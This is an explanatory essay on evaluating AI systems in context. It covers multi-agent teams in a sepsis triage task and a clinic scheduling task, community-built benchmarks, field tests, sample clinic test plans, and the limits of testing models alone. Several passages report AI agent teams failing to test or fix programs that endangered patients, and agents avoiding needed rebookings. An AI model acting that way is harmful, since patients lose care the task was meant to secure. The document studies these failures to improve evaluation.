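A team of agents is a small organisation that researchers can reorganise and run again. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

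With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On the second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

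Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

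A weakness of that analysis is that the model labelling the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but a bad outcome may still have influenced its labels. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The tests of remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers changed how the team was organised and measured the result. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a programmer with authority to change anyone's code.

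Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's behaviour as the standard of correctness. They assume that it strikes an acceptable balance between patients and costs, but a hospital might disagree. The gap between the team and the single agent therefore shows how much a team changes the outcome, but not whether the single agent is safe.

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies four settings where users compete for something limited. In one, an outpatient clinic has a full calendar, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one.

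The researchers measured success rates when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. They compared one agent that handled every call with a team that had a separate agent for each caller.

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
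| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Scattered information explains part of the difference. When callers gave all the facts at once, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8%. But for 80% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving someone else's appointment. Letting agents message each other did not always help, and Opus 5's teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

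Clearer instructions had a much larger effect. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. An investigator who blamed the model for the original failures would have missed a fix that required no retraining.

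### Standards set with the people affected

Few evaluators give the people affected a say in what counts as an error. Hamna, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) did so with Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They developed it with civil-society organisations and community members, whose feedback influenced how the questions were chosen, the test built and the answers scored. Evaluators can run the finished test automatically on new models, but its standard for errors still depends on which communities took part.

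Researchers can also watch people use a system before choosing any error categories. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), two researchers studied fifteen interviews conducted by an AI system and flagged each point where the bot failed to get needed information or the participant seemed confused about what it was doing. They then grouped the flags by cause. One group was long silences that left people unsure whether the bot was still active, which a transcript without timings would not show. Fifteen interviews are enough to show that such problems recur, but they may have missed other kinds.

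*MonitrLLM* (2026) includes categories for failures that users described but that weren't always apparent from the transcripts. An organisation's complaint and appeal records could also reveal failures that transcripts don't show. Evaluators could count the objections that staff upheld, measure how long corrections took, and look for complaints that fitted none of the organisation's categories. These records would still leave out anyone who gave up without complaining.

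Field testing is related to this work but usually more controlled. *Reality Check* (2025) describes it as observing people who use an AI system over several sessions under semi-controlled conditions. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that a pilot by the American standards agency NIST combined field tests with model tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios, including meal planning. The pilot used testers' perceptions as well as experts' judgements (NIST, 2025), but people have less influence when they rate an application than when they are asked what it should do.

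A field test can also leave out the people with most at stake. In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), 34 professional counsellors tried an AI assistant for online counselling, but 13 trained students played their clients. The test shows how counsellors use the assistant, but it can't show whether someone in distress would find its suggestions helpful.

### Four test plans for the clinic

The invented clinic could test its booking agent under any of the four typologies. The times below are rough.

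| Typology | Sample | Measure | Time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1,000 past requests | Share of bookings that match the request | One day | A booking differs from the request |
| Human factors | 300 requests, each run undisturbed, with an interruption, with a calendar error message and with a wrong free slot; receptionists checking 100 bookings | Errors in each condition, detection and recovery; planted errors that receptionists catch | Three weeks | The agent skips a step it completes when undisturbed, or someone approves a wrong booking |
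| Sociology of organisations | 20 wrong bookings for fictitious patients, half on days without checking staff; four staged complaints | Errors that get past the clinic; time until the manager suspends the agent | Two months | A wrong confirmation goes out, or a serious complaint doesn't reach the manager that day |
| Anthropology of AI | 60 patients chosen at random; three months of complaints | Appointments that patients can keep; what happens when they object | Three months | A patient can't use a booking that matches the record, or has no way to get it changed |

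The first plan is the only one the clinic could easily repeat after every update. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 1,000 would usually give a result between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough for the clinic to notice a large change.

The human factors plan uses the same requests in all four conditions so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for the effect of an interruption. Three hundred requests should be enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one. The part with receptionists takes longer because they need to check bookings at their normal pace, without knowing which contain planted errors.

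The organisational plan has to include days when nobody is at the checking desk, because errors reached patients only on those days and a small random sample could easily miss those days. By using fictitious patients, the clinic can find the weakness without sending anyone to the wrong appointment.

The interviews are meant to find problems that nobody has listed. If 5% of patients depend on a carer whose hours don't fit the form, a random sample of 60 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would include about three on average, which is enough to discover the problem but too few to estimate how common it is.

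### Can a model be evaluated apart from its setting?

One good reason to test a model by itself is that its dangerous abilities can carry over to other uses. If a model can help design a weapon, every product built on it may provide the same help, and anyone who downloads its weights can discard the filters and supervision around it. The safety frameworks that Mylius discusses therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has promised to add protections.

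The written biology study supports this approach. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A trial with novices would therefore have underestimated what a more skilled user could obtain. Developers who want to know the most a model could contribute to harm should test it directly, with the best prompts and tools they can find.

The second reason is that there are too many settings to test. A popular model may serve hospitals, schools and banks, each with its own staff and software, and results from one setting may not apply to another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a developer who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

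The case against testing models alone is that the results can mislead in either direction. In the medical and laboratory trials, people got less help from the models than the models' written scores suggested. In the studies of teams, the teams did worse than a single agent's results suggested. Evaluators therefore can't just lower every model's score by a standard amount. Model rankings can also change. In the appointment study, GPT-5.6-sol did best when one agent served everyone, but it came third when each caller had a separate agent, and Opus 5 did best. Kroll and colleagues warn that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, and this applies here even when every component is a copy of the same model.

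These results are a convincing argument against using a model's score to predict what will happen in a clinic, but a much weaker one against capability tests, which measure what a skilled person could do with a model. A developer can reasonably restrict a model because of its score on a written test, even if most novices using it would fail in the laboratory.

Evaluators can start an analysis of unsafe control actions with the worst losses, then test only the few settings most likely to cause them. They may choose the wrong settings, but a developer who tests only the model has also chosen a setting, usually a single user with a clear request and working tools.

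A stronger objection is that these studies take a lot of time and computation. Based on average attendance, participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory trial, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial had finished. Studies of agents need no volunteers, but running all of Paliskara and colleagues' arrangements once still takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A company would therefore have to save such studies for major releases or for new uses in which errors could kill someone.

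Trials in real settings are also harder to repeat and compare than benchmarks, because their results depend on the staff and patients involved. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes regular trials in which large panels of remote participants do set tasks, which would make results easier to compare. These trials could show how people use a chatbot, but not how a particular ward responds when the chatbot fails.

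Another solution is to rebuild a setting as a simulator. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in a simulated cockpit and gave them 73 emergency tasks. Each aircraft's official handbook set the standard of correctness. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and never broke a safety rule. A violation failed the run even if the model later corrected it. The best model succeeded in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs for only 53.4% of tasks. Models also skipped steps that they had carried out in other runs of the same task.

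The simulator responds the same way to the same actions, so evaluators can compare models fairly and replay their errors. However, Yuan and colleagues gave the models neither the emergency procedures nor a checklist, both of which a real assistant might have.

Simulation works well for equipment that follows known rules, such as a fuel pump or an appointment calendar, but less well for people, as the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study showed. The clinic could run its agent against a simulated calendar after every update, including interruptions and faulty results. But a simulated patient would mention a carer's hours only if someone had thought to include them.
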